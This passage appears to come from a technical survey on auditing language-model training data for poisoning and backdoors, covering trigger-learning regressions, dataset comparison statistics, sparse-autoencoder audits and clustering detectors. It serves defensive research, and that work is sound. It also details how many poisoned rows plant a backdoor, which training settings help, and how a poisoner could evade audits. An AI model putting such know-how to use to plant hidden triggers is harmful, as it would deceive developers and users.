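In the denominator, *c*/*n*ₚ is the size of the unlearned part relative to the trigger's, and it shrinks as poisoned rows increase. The term *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c) is the size of the task's part relative to the trigger's, and it shrinks as matching clean rows increase. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500, *n*ₚ = 5,000 and *q* = 1, the trait divides as follows.

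| Clean rows | Attributed to the trigger (*L*) | Attributed to the task | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Clarke and colleagues chose these values of *a* and *c* for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% is not evidence for the formula. But the formula does reproduce the shape of the results. Unrelated clean data has no effect, because *q* = 0 removes *n*_c from the formula. *L* stays below 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ) however much clean data there is, and this limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned rows. When the total is fixed, *L* peaks at a poisoned share of about √*q*/(1 + √*q*), which is never more than half.

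Measurements inside two of the students fit this account. They show how far each student's representations shifted from the original model's in the direction that an instruction to answer in German produces. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units with the name and 51 with other names, too small to change its answers. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units with the name.

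The regression does not account for several results. Poisoned rows alone taught the backdoor to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, when there were 50,000 or more of them, although under the formula they can never have much effect without clean rows. With the misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%, even though under the formula more rows of both kinds should strengthen the effect. The formula also omits the training method. Models process rows in batches, and with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, no run learned the German backdoor at batch sizes of 64 or less, while all three runs at a batch size of 256 showed at least a trace of it.

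### Whether the number or the share of poisoned rows matters

A few hundred suspicious rows can deserve an auditor's attention even in a very large dataset, because the share of poisoned rows is not all that matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the study of 250 tampered documents mentioned earlier, gives strong evidence for this. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the ordinary rows from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly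 changed the attack success rate.

Other findings suggest that the share is what matters. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues reported in 2025 that subliminal learning nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training on 6,000-row mixtures of correct and incorrect data, with emergent misalignment appearing somewhere between 25% and 75% incorrect data. Because the total was fixed, the number of incorrect rows rose with their share, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

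The settings differ in whether anything in the prompt distinguishes the poisoned rows from the clean ones. In the usual subliminal learning experiment, nothing in the prompt does, so the model can't learn one habit for the first teacher's rows and another for the second's, and the clean rows directly counteract the poisoned ones. When a trigger marks the poisoned rows, the model can learn both habits.

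An experiment by Clarke and colleagues with risky financial advice shows the difference. After training on 1,500 rows of bad advice without a trigger, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 rows of general instructions cut this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the level of the original model. When the researchers marked the bad rows with a system prompt that asked for malicious behaviour, adding the same 30,000 rows still left 49% to 54% of answers misaligned with that prompt, but only 3.3% to 5.4% without it. Using a meaningless label instead of the prompt, on 6,000 bad rows, gave a rate of 39% to 44%. Each setting had only two to four runs, but the gaps are wide.

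The regression can reconcile this with the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues. Their datasets always contained equal numbers of harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer, and harmful questions with no trigger and a refusal. The number of contrasting refusals therefore grew with the number of poisoned rows. They varied the number of ordinary instructions, which resemble harmful questions much less than the refused questions do. If *q* is 1 for the refusals and 0 for the instructions, the formula becomes *L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *n*ₚ)), which depends only on the number of poisoned rows.

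Two tests on AI agents, models that act by running commands or using software tools, show that 250 is not a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and benign rows separately when fine-tuning agents. No backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned rows, even when those rows made up nearly half of the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. The benign rows mainly kept the behaviour hidden. When there were at least as many benign rows as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command by poisoning its original training data. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, only 1.4% of prompts with the trigger led the agent to run the command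 at least once in 32 attempts.

A model can learn a hidden backdoor even without benign training examples to contrast with the harmful ones. In one experiment in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model trained only on harmful medical data with a trigger gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.0% when it was absent. Adding benign data changed these rates only slightly. The effect of mixing can also vary by test question. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, average misalignment under their coding system prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share.

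An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which of these situations applies. A low share of suspicious rows is reassuring only if no feature distinguishes them from the rest, and backdoor rows have such a feature by definition.

### Auditing the mixture

Auditors should therefore examine the final training mixture, with the same proportions, system prompts and formatting that the developer will use. Checking each source separately is still useful for finding explicit harm and deciding whom to ask about it, but the mixture can still be harmful even if every source passes. Testing every possible combination would be impractical, since ten sources can form 1,023 of them, and it is unnecessary because the developer will train on only one.

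A trial fine-tune on a small random sample of the mixture takes less compute than one on the full mixture, but it can miss the effect. A 10% sample has the same poisoned share but only a tenth as many poisoned rows. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists and did not learn it from 400. Clarke and colleagues found that the same poisoned share could produce the effect at a high rate in a large dataset and at 0% in a small one. The trial should also use the batch size and optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters) planned for the real training. With a plain optimiser instead of the usual adaptive one, the German backdoor never appeared.

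Any addition to the mixture calls for a new audit, even if the added rows are clean. The additions that look most like the existing data are the most suspicious because they provide the strongest contrast. This applies when clean rows are mixed in with the poisoned ones. When Souly and colleagues instead continued training on clean data after planting a backdoor, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

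It is uncertain how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves and worked with two language models of roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters, plus the small digit classifier. Almost all of the language-model runs used LoRA. When they updated all the parameters of the smaller language model instead, it learned to answer in German in all nine runs, but in six of them it later stopped. They did not test full-parameter training on larger models, or training from scratch. Still, auditing the mixture makes sense even if the effect is rare, because the developer has to assemble the mixture anyway and the extra work is mostly repeating the audit when the data changes.

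With the whole mixture, the auditor can also look for features that occur in only one source. A first name, a prompt template, a system prompt or a tag naming the model that wrote the answers could act as a trigger, whether or not anyone intended it. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) similarly notes that datasets collected for the same task are meant to teach a shared ability, but that poisoning or incidental choices in building them can add behaviour specific to one source.

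When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the rows, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in each of the nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%. They suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this as a defence. It would not work for every feature. If a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones, the feature that marks a bad source could be its subject, such as medicine, and removing that would leave little useful data. In that case the auditor can at least include the distinguishing feature in the test prompts, since the German backdoor did not appear in any test that left out the name.

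## Comparing a dataset's statistics with a trusted reference

An auditor can check the final training mixture with the least computing by measuring simple features of its rows, such as word counts, and comparing them with the same features in a reference dataset, which is data the auditor believes to be clean. This doesn't require training a language model.

The auditor first chooses a reference dataset, which should resemble the suspect data in everything except the possible poisoning. If the suspect rows come from a larger public collection, that is the natural choice. The auditor then chooses features, which can be anything a program can measure on every row, such as its words and phrases, its length, its topic, whether the assistant refuses, or whether a certain cue in the prompt appears with a certain kind of answer. For each feature, the auditor computes the difference between the two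 datasets and divides it by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce.

With many features, some large differences will appear by chance. An auditor who tests 10,000 words at a 5% false positive rate will get about 500 false alarms even if both datasets come from the same source. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a difference counts as significant only if it is at least about 4.6 standard errors.

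The last step is to read the rows behind each remaining difference, because a feature's name can mislead. In one preference dataset studied in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's predicted chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. The rows showed that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people who chose between the replies were politically centrist or left-leaning.

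A score for a whole dataset can also come from checking each example separately, without a trusted reference. The scanner in LatticeFlow AI's *Data Poisoning* has a language model judge each row independently, then reports the share of rows that pass.

### Why totals can reveal what rows cannot

The example of logit-linear selection, with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.05, works for any feature. If the feature follows a bell curve and poisoning raises it by 0.05 in every row, it distinguishes a single poisoned row from a single clean one hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of Φ(0.05/√2) = 0.514, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But the average of *n* rows has a standard error of 1/√*n*. With 10,000 rows that is 0.01, so the poisoned average lies 5 standard errors from the clean one. This difference would remain significant after a correction for testing 10,000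 features.

If poisoning affects only a share *f* of the rows, the average moves by 0.05*f*, and the gap is 0.05*f*√*n* standard errors.

| Rows | Gap if all rows shift | Gap if 10% of rows shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 5 |

Diluting the poison tenfold therefore requires a hundred times as many rows to detect it equally well. The table also assumes that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. If the auditor instead estimates that average from a reference sample of the same size, the gaps shrink by a factor of √2, so the 5 becomes 3.5.

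There is a general limit on what any audit of the data can achieve, whichever features it uses. Let *Q* be the distribution that clean rows come from and *P* the distribution of rows in a poisoned dataset, and suppose that the rows are independent. An audit amounts to a rule for which datasets to flag. The gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate, both per dataset, cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Because KL adds up over independent rows, *n* rows have *n* times the KL of one, which gives

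detection rate − false positive rate ≤ √(*n* · KL(*P*‖*Q*) / 2).

KL(*P*‖*Q*) is the average, over rows drawn from the poisoned distribution *P*, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each row is under *P* than under the clean distribution *Q*. It measures how much evidence of poisoning a typical row from *P* contains. If KL is 0.00001, the bound is 0.07 for a dataset of 1,000 rows and 0.5 for one of 50,000. At a 5% false positive rate, no audit could then detect more than 12% of poisoned datasets with 1,000 rows, or 55% of those with 50,000.

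In the example with 10% of rows shifted, KL is about 0.0000125, and the bound for 10,000 rows is 0.25. Replacing the average with a more sophisticated statistic would therefore not solve the problem. The auditor needs more rows or a different feature.

The bound also constrains the poisoner, because training a model and checking whether it misbehaves is itself a rule for flagging datasets. If the behaviour appears in 90% of training runs on poisoned data and 5% of runs on clean data, then *n* · KL must be at least 2 × 0.85², or about 1.4. A reliable attack therefore has to leave some statistical trace in the data. But the trace may be in a feature that nobody thinks to measure, and the bound does not identify which feature that is.

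### Letting a classifier find the difference

An auditor who doesn't know which statistics to compare can train a classifier to tell the dataset from the reference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the rows of one dataset 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* held-out rows. If the accuracy is clearly higher, the datasets differ, and the rows that the classifier labels with the most confidence show where.

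They also derive how often the test will succeed. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the detection rate at a false positive rate of α is approximately

Φ( (ε√*n* − *z*/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where *z* is the number of standard errors that chance exceeds with probability α, or 1.645 for 5%. In the example where every row shifts by 0.05, even the best possible classifier is right only 51% of the time, so ε is 0.01. With 10,000 held-out rows, half from each dataset, the detection rate is 64%. If only 10% of the rows shift, it drops to 7%, barely above the false positive rate.

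*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two disadvantages of using a classifier's accuracy as the test. The rows used to train the classifier can't be used for the test, which matters in a small dataset, and counting only right and wrong answers discards information. In the example, the accuracy is 2 standard errors above chance, while directly comparing the averages of the same 10,000 rows gives a difference of 2.5 standard errors. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the classifier's probabilities instead. The odds the classifier gives for a row, multiplied by a known constant, estimate how many times more likely the row is in one dataset than in the other. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, and the most powerful possible test would also be based on the ratio.

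On real text, these tests too easily detect differences between ordinary collections whose makers filtered the web in slightly different ways. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a small classifier that identified which of two public collections of web pages, C4 and FineWeb, a passage came from with 88% accuracy, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. When the classifier chose among three such collections, its accuracy was between 74% and 80.5%, depending on the three, compared with 33% for guessing.

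### Honest datasets also differ

A test that asks whether two datasets have the same distribution will therefore flag nearly every honest dataset that is large enough. Honest preference datasets, for example, can differ widely in the traits they encourage. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured these traits and found a preference for polite replies in two datasets (strengths of 0.14 and 0.15) but almost none in a third (0.01). Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make a reply more likely to be preferred in data from Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic.

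To solve this problem, the auditor needs more reference datasets rather than more rows. Suppose the averages of honest datasets vary around the reference with a standard deviation of 0.2. A shift of 0.05 is then a quarter of a standard deviation, whether the dataset has ten thousand rows or ten million. If the suspect dataset is clean and comparable with 19 honest ones, it has a 5% chance of having the highest average of the 20. So without assumptions about how honest datasets vary, a 5% false positive rate requires 19 references for a single feature, which is more than most auditors will have. Testing 200 features with the Bonferroni correction requires 3,999.

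Using a better reference is usually more practical than using more references. *Phantom Transfer* tested its word-frequency filter with references of very different quality. The filter flags rows based on the ratio between how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in the reference, counting a word missing from the reference as occurring once. The basic version used Alpaca as the reference, and the researchers set the threshold so that the filter flagged 5% of rows in Dolly. The oracle version used a clean copy of the poisoned dataset, which a real auditor would rarely have.

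The basic version detected every row in a backdoor dataset whose trigger was an odd inserted word, with no false positives. It also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset. The oracle version found all the rows that give the assistant Hitler's biography, but none of the poisoned rows in a dataset about Israeli dishes. Word counts are therefore unreliable even with a near-perfect reference, and they are little help in detecting data built to look clean.

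Sometimes the dataset itself contains a close reference. One source in the mixture can serve as the reference for another source meant for the same task. In preference data, the rejected replies can serve as the reference for the preferred ones. Both answer the same prompts, which removes many irrelevant differences.

### Comparing concepts instead of words

Word counts miss anything that people can express in many different words, such as flattery. Recent work therefore compares datasets by features from inside a language model. A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, each of which usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert this list into a much longer one that is almost all zeros and from which it can reconstruct the original. The entries in the longer list, called features, often correspond to something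 a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers typically label a feature by showing a language model some texts in which the feature is active and some in which it isn't.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use one such model, Llama 3.3 70B, to read data written by any model or person. They calculate the share of documents in each dataset in which a feature is active, then subtract one share from the other. They keep differences above 3 percentage points, relabel the 200 features with the largest differences and have a language model summarise them. A threshold like this is better for detecting broad changes in style than small numbers of poisoned examples. The 90 biographical rows about Hitler made up 2.9% of the dataset that contained them, so a feature found only in those rows would fall just below the threshold.

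In a test on replies rewritten in different tones, the five features with the largest differences matched the real change with an average score of 0.80 out of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.78 by reading the two datasets and describing the main difference. On film descriptions of different genres, GPT-5 did better, scoring 0.90 against 0.75 for the features. The features had a clearer advantage in comparisons of one model's replies with those of nine others, and generating hypotheses with language models alone used two to eight times as many tokens. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares collections of images by combining sparse autoencoders with estimates of the ratio between two distributions.

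The method can also look for a cue that goes with a kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of features *i* and *j* by their normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[ *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)) ] / (−log *P*(*i*, *j*)),

which is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if a cue and a kind of answer each occur in 100 of 10,000 rows, chance would put them together in about one row. If they occur together in 80, the NPMI is 0.91. Most high scores are trivial, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

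To test this, the researchers added texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 10,000 varied documents. The feature method recovered the correlations when the added texts made up between 0.1% and 1% of the total. A language model that read the same data in ten batches identified the emojis in Croatian text in two batches when those texts made up 0.5% of the data, and in none at 0.2%. These correlations were easy to see once pointed out, so the test provides little evidence about subtler ones.

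### What these comparisons found in real training data

In 10,000 rows of Tülu 3's training data, the method found that mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt correlated with a feature for "hope" in the reply. The correlation came from a set of mathematics answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the model that wrote them had used because of a formatting instruction. Tülu 3 learned the phrase and also used it in answers to some programming questions, particularly multi-part ones that told a story about a character. The language-model baseline missed the correlation. The habit is harmless, but the audit found an odd correlation in the data and confirmed its effect on the trained model without anyone knowing beforehand what to look for.

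Movva and colleagues found a more serious problem in votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the replies of two models. After controlling for length, refusal had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a reply's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. People had chosen unsafe answers over correct refusals of toxic requests. A reward model, which learns to score replies, picked the right answer to only 8.9% of safety questions after training on this data, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers used the refusal statistic from the whole dataset to find particular rows to correct. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 rows where the refusal feature was strongest, the model's accuracy on these questions rose to 46.2%, with no loss of overall performance.

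In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether such differences predict what a model learns, using Dolci, an open preference dataset. Sparse-autoencoder features can be very narrow, so they grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped the rows by what the replies are about. For each pairing of a feature group with a row group, they measured how much more often the features appeared in preferred replies than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction matters because preferred replies may be longer and so contain more of almost every feature. They also required each difference to have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This check is weak on its own, because pure noise passes it half the time, but they combined it with the size of the effect.

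The audit found rows that would train a model to comply with unsafe requests, give flattering answers to physics questions and recognize which benchmark a question came from. Training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci confirmed these effects, including weaker safeguards. Across the feature groups, the differences in the data predicted the changes in the model's replies with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The R² was 0.58 for a variant that examined how replies differed for particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

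Dolci also shows why an auditor should check every stage of training. Bhalla and colleagues removed rows with questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They adapted their method to ordinary prompt-and-reply data, which has no rejected replies, and found a much larger group of such rows in an earlier training stage.

All of these comparisons depend on which features the autoencoder has. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that a single training run probably misses some interpretable features. Some gaps may also be deliberate. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of their autoencoder's 65,536 features, possibly because its maker, Goodfire, had removed many harmful features, which are the ones an auditor looking for harmful patterns would want.

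It is also unclear how well the method would detect a poisoner who is trying to hide. The problems in Tülu 3, LMArena and Dolci were all unintended. Bhalla and colleagues poisoned some data themselves, but they used it to test ways of blocking a trait they already knew about. A poisoner who knows which features an auditor will compare can choose rows whose averages match the reference, so the auditor should keep some of the features secret.

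## Finding poisoned groups by clustering and outlier detection

An auditor without a good reference dataset can still look for poison by comparing the rows with each other. Clustering and outlier detection do this by turning each row into a representation and searching for rows that differ from the rest. Both assume that poisoned rows are a minority and that their representations differ from those of clean rows. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses one of these methods as part of a defence, explains that a backdoor might cause this difference because the poisoned rows share a trigger. As the model learns to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen answer, the representations of these rows become more similar to each other than to those of clean rows.

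Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, but fine-tuning data for language models has no such labels.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a classifier on the untrusted data. They run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the classifier uses to compute its answer. They then group the examples by label and compress each example's activations to ten numbers. They split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its examples.

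The method relies on the classifier using different features to assign the same label to genuine and poisoned examples. Suppose a poisoner puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The classifier identifies a genuine speed limit sign by its usual features, but it assigns that label to a poisoned picture based on the features of a stop sign together with the sticker.

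On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. In a test on text, the researchers added an invented signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the method separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones perfectly.

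Clustering also worked when a class was varied. The researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and still got 99.9% accuracy. They attribute this to the classifier no longer having to distinguish a 7 from an 8, while still having to distinguish both from a 4. If so, the method worked largely because the labels trained the classifier to ignore variation among the legitimate images but preserve their difference from the poisoned ones. Training a language model on prompts and replies does not similarly teach it to treat recipes and tax advice alike.

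### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for a single direction that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. They train a classifier, take its representations of all examples with one label, subtract the average, and find the direction in which the representations vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along this direction. They delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain the classifier.

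To see when this works, let *e* be the poisoned share of the rows and *D* the displacement, the vector from the clean average to the poisoned average. The overall average lies a fraction *e* of the way along *D*. The clean average is therefore −*eD* from it, and the poisoned average is (1 − *e*)*D* from it. Weighting each group by its share, the two offsets contribute

(1 − *e*)*e*²*DD*ᵀ + *e*(1 − *e*)²*DD*ᵀ = *e*(1 − *e*)*DD*ᵀ

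to the covariance matrix, which records how much the rows vary in every direction. The rest of the matrix is the average of the variation within the two groups. Poisoning thus adds a variance of *e*(1 − *e*)‖*D*‖² along *D*, where ‖*D*‖ is the length of the displacement, and adds none at right angles to it.

With unlimited rows and equal noise in every direction, any displacement would make *D* the leading direction. In a finite dataset, chance also makes some directions vary more than others. If the noise has variance 1 in each of *p* dimensions and there are *n* rows, a standard result from random matrix theory says that the leading direction starts to reflect *D* only when

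*e*(1 − *e*)‖*D*‖² > √(*p*/*n*).

With 5,000 rows and 768 dimensions, a common size for text representations, the right-hand side is about 0.39. If 5% of rows are poisoned, *e*(1 − *e*) is 0.0475, so the displacement must exceed about 2.9 standard deviations of the noise.

A displacement of 6 adds a variance of 1.71, more than four times the threshold, so the leading direction has a correlation of about 0.93 with the true one. The method would delete 375 rows, including nearly all of the 250 poisoned ones. A displacement of 1 adds only 0.0475, about an eighth of the threshold, so the leading direction is essentially random. The 375 deleted rows would then include about 19 poisoned ones, no more than random deletion would remove.

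Collecting more data solves only part of the problem. With about 340,000 rows, a displacement of 1 would begin to affect the leading direction. But poisoned and clean rows overlap so much that even an auditor who knew the direction exactly could separate them with an AUROC of only 0.76.

A smaller poisoned share also makes detection harder. At 1%, the displacement has to exceed 6.3 standard deviations. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports a 100% attack success rate even with 1% of the data poisoned.

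Tran and colleagues prove a more cautious guarantee that assumes no particular shape for the noise. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction and the displacement *D* satisfies ‖*D*‖² ≥ 6σ²/*e*, then there is a cutoff with less than a share *e* of the clean examples above it and less than a share *e* of the poisoned examples below it. At 5% poisoning, this requires a displacement of about 11 standard deviations.

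Their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. When they added poisoned pictures of cars to the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the leading direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. In the eight main attacks with 250 poisoned images, the method left between 0 and 57 of them in the data. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. The method did not work on the raw images.

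The auditor needs an estimate of the poisoned share. If the auditor doesn't know which label the attacker chose, they also have to delete examples from every class, and most of those will be clean. For example, deleting 375 images from each of ten classes removes 3,750, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

### Correcting for honest variation

Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that clean rows have a variance of 10 along one direction, perhaps because they cover two very different subjects, and a variance of 1 along *D*. At 5% poisoning, *D* becomes the leading direction only if the displacement exceeds about 14 standard deviations. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that poisoned images commonly differ from clean ones along such low-variance directions.

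Their method first keeps only the *k* directions with the most variation. It then estimates the average and covariance of the clean rows with a robust estimator, designed so that a minority of corrupted rows can't distort the result much. Next it whitens the data, rescaling every direction so that the clean rows have a variance of about 1 in each. An ordinary covariance estimate would be less suitable because it includes the variance that the poison adds, so whitening with it would hide the poison along with the normal variation.

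To score the whitened rows, SPECTRE combines two simpler measures. A row's squared length works well when the poison affects many directions, and its squared projection onto the leading direction works well when the poison affects one. For a whitened row *h*, the combined score is

τ(*h*) = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp[α(*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1)],

where *S* is the covariance of all whitened rows, ‖*S*‖ its largest variance, *I* the identity matrix and tr(*Q*) the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries. Setting α to 0 gives the squared length divided by *k*, and a very large α gives the squared projection. Hayase and colleagues use 4. On one attack with 250 poisoned images, this left 30 of them in the data, compared with 69 for the squared length and 97 for the projection.

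The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after cleaning the data and retraining. In the attacks with two or three triggers, each poisoned training image contained only one trigger, while the test images contained all of them.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
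| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

In the second row, the attack was stronger with either of the two older defences than with no defence. Hayase and colleagues observed that spectral signatures removed clean images in such cases, which raises the share of poison in what remains. SPECTRE also did better on poisoned images that matched their labels and would look unobjectionable to a reviewer. In one such attack with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 1, activation clustering 17 and SPECTRE all 125.

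SPECTRE has to discard most directions before estimating the covariance, because the number of rows needed for a robust estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. If it keeps too few directions, it may lose the one that reveals the poison, and if it keeps too many, the estimate becomes unreliable. The theory also assumes that clean rows follow a bell curve. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later found that SPECTRE detected poison well in some image datasets but never exceeded 50% accuracy on another, even though the researchers restricted the search to the label under attack.

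Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced isolation forest in 2008 as a general method for finding anomalies. It draws a small random sample of rows and splits it repeatedly, each time at a random value of one coordinate of the representation, until every row is alone. It then repeats the process with many other samples. This doesn't require estimating a covariance. Unusual rows tend to need fewer splits. If a row needs *h* splits on average, its score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *c* is the number expected for an ordinary row, about 10.2 in a sample of 256. An ordinary row scores 0.5, and one that needs only 5 splits scores 0.71.

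This method is better at finding scattered outliers than poison that forms a tight group, because separating similar rows from each other takes many splits. It can also miss a small shift across many coordinates. The spectral method easily finds a displacement of 6 standard deviations, but if that displacement is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, each one shifts by only 0.22 standard deviations.

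### Methods for generated text

RFTC (reference filtration and TF-IDF clustering) works on the answers in a fine-tuning dataset and needs no labels. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first have a small model that does the same task answer every prompt. They then split each answer in the dataset into short sentences and calculate the share of each sentence's two-word sequences that also appear in the small model's answer. They treat a row as suspicious if this share is below 10% for any sentence.

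This filter alone wrongly flagged between 11% and 15% of clean rows, since a small model often words a correct answer differently. The second step therefore clusters the suspicious answers by their TF-IDF word profiles, which give a word more weight if it is frequent in the answer and less if it is common across the answers. RFTC applies k-means with up to ten clusters, treats the most spread-out cluster as clean and removes the others, on the assumption that poisoned answers resemble each other more than clean ones.

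The researchers tested RFTC on two sets of Chinese–English translations and a set of questions about short texts. It detected 95.9% to 99.8% of poisoned rows in the main tests and had a false positive rate of 0.0%. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, on the unfiltered data gave attack success rates of 79.9% to 98.7%. After filtering, the rate was 0.0% every time. ONION, an earlier method that looks for out-of-place words in the prompt, detected every poisoned row with a single-word trigger but also flagged 59% to 85% of clean rows.

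These results probably overstate how well RFTC would detect harm spread across ordinary answers. In every attack, the poisoned answers contained one of at most three fixed, irrelevant sentences, so an auditor could likely have found them by counting repeated sentences. RFTC was also less reliable when few rows were poisoned. In one set of 10,000 translations with 1% of rows poisoned, it detected only 65.4% of the poisoned rows. On clean versions of the three datasets, it flagged 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of rows, so a few percent of flagged rows doesn't show that a dataset is poisoned.

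The comparison with a second model suits tasks with a narrow range of correct answers, such as translation, where two good versions of a sentence share many word pairs. It is less suited to open-ended tasks, since two good poems about the sea may share almost none. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging open-ended answers remains difficult.

Another approach tracks how the model learns each row. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues record the model's error on every row after each epoch, or pass through the data. Their method, Telltale, discards the epochs before the model's overall error levels off. It compresses each row's remaining error values with a small neural network, then applies a Fourier transform, which describes the series by the strength and timing of its fluctuations. Finally, it runs DBSCAN, which clusters rows in dense regions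 and treats isolated ones as outliers. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN can return a single cluster.

On film reviews with 3% of the data poisoned, Telltale detected 99.4% of the poisoned rows with a false positive rate of 0.17%. On questions sorted into six types, with 1% poisoned, it detected 95.4% with a false positive rate of 0.38%. Both tests used small classifiers, trained for 50 and 100 epochs. Developers often fine-tune language models for only one to three epochs, which would give Telltale almost nothing to analyse. Recording the error more often within each epoch might help, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this or any language model.

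### When the assumptions fail

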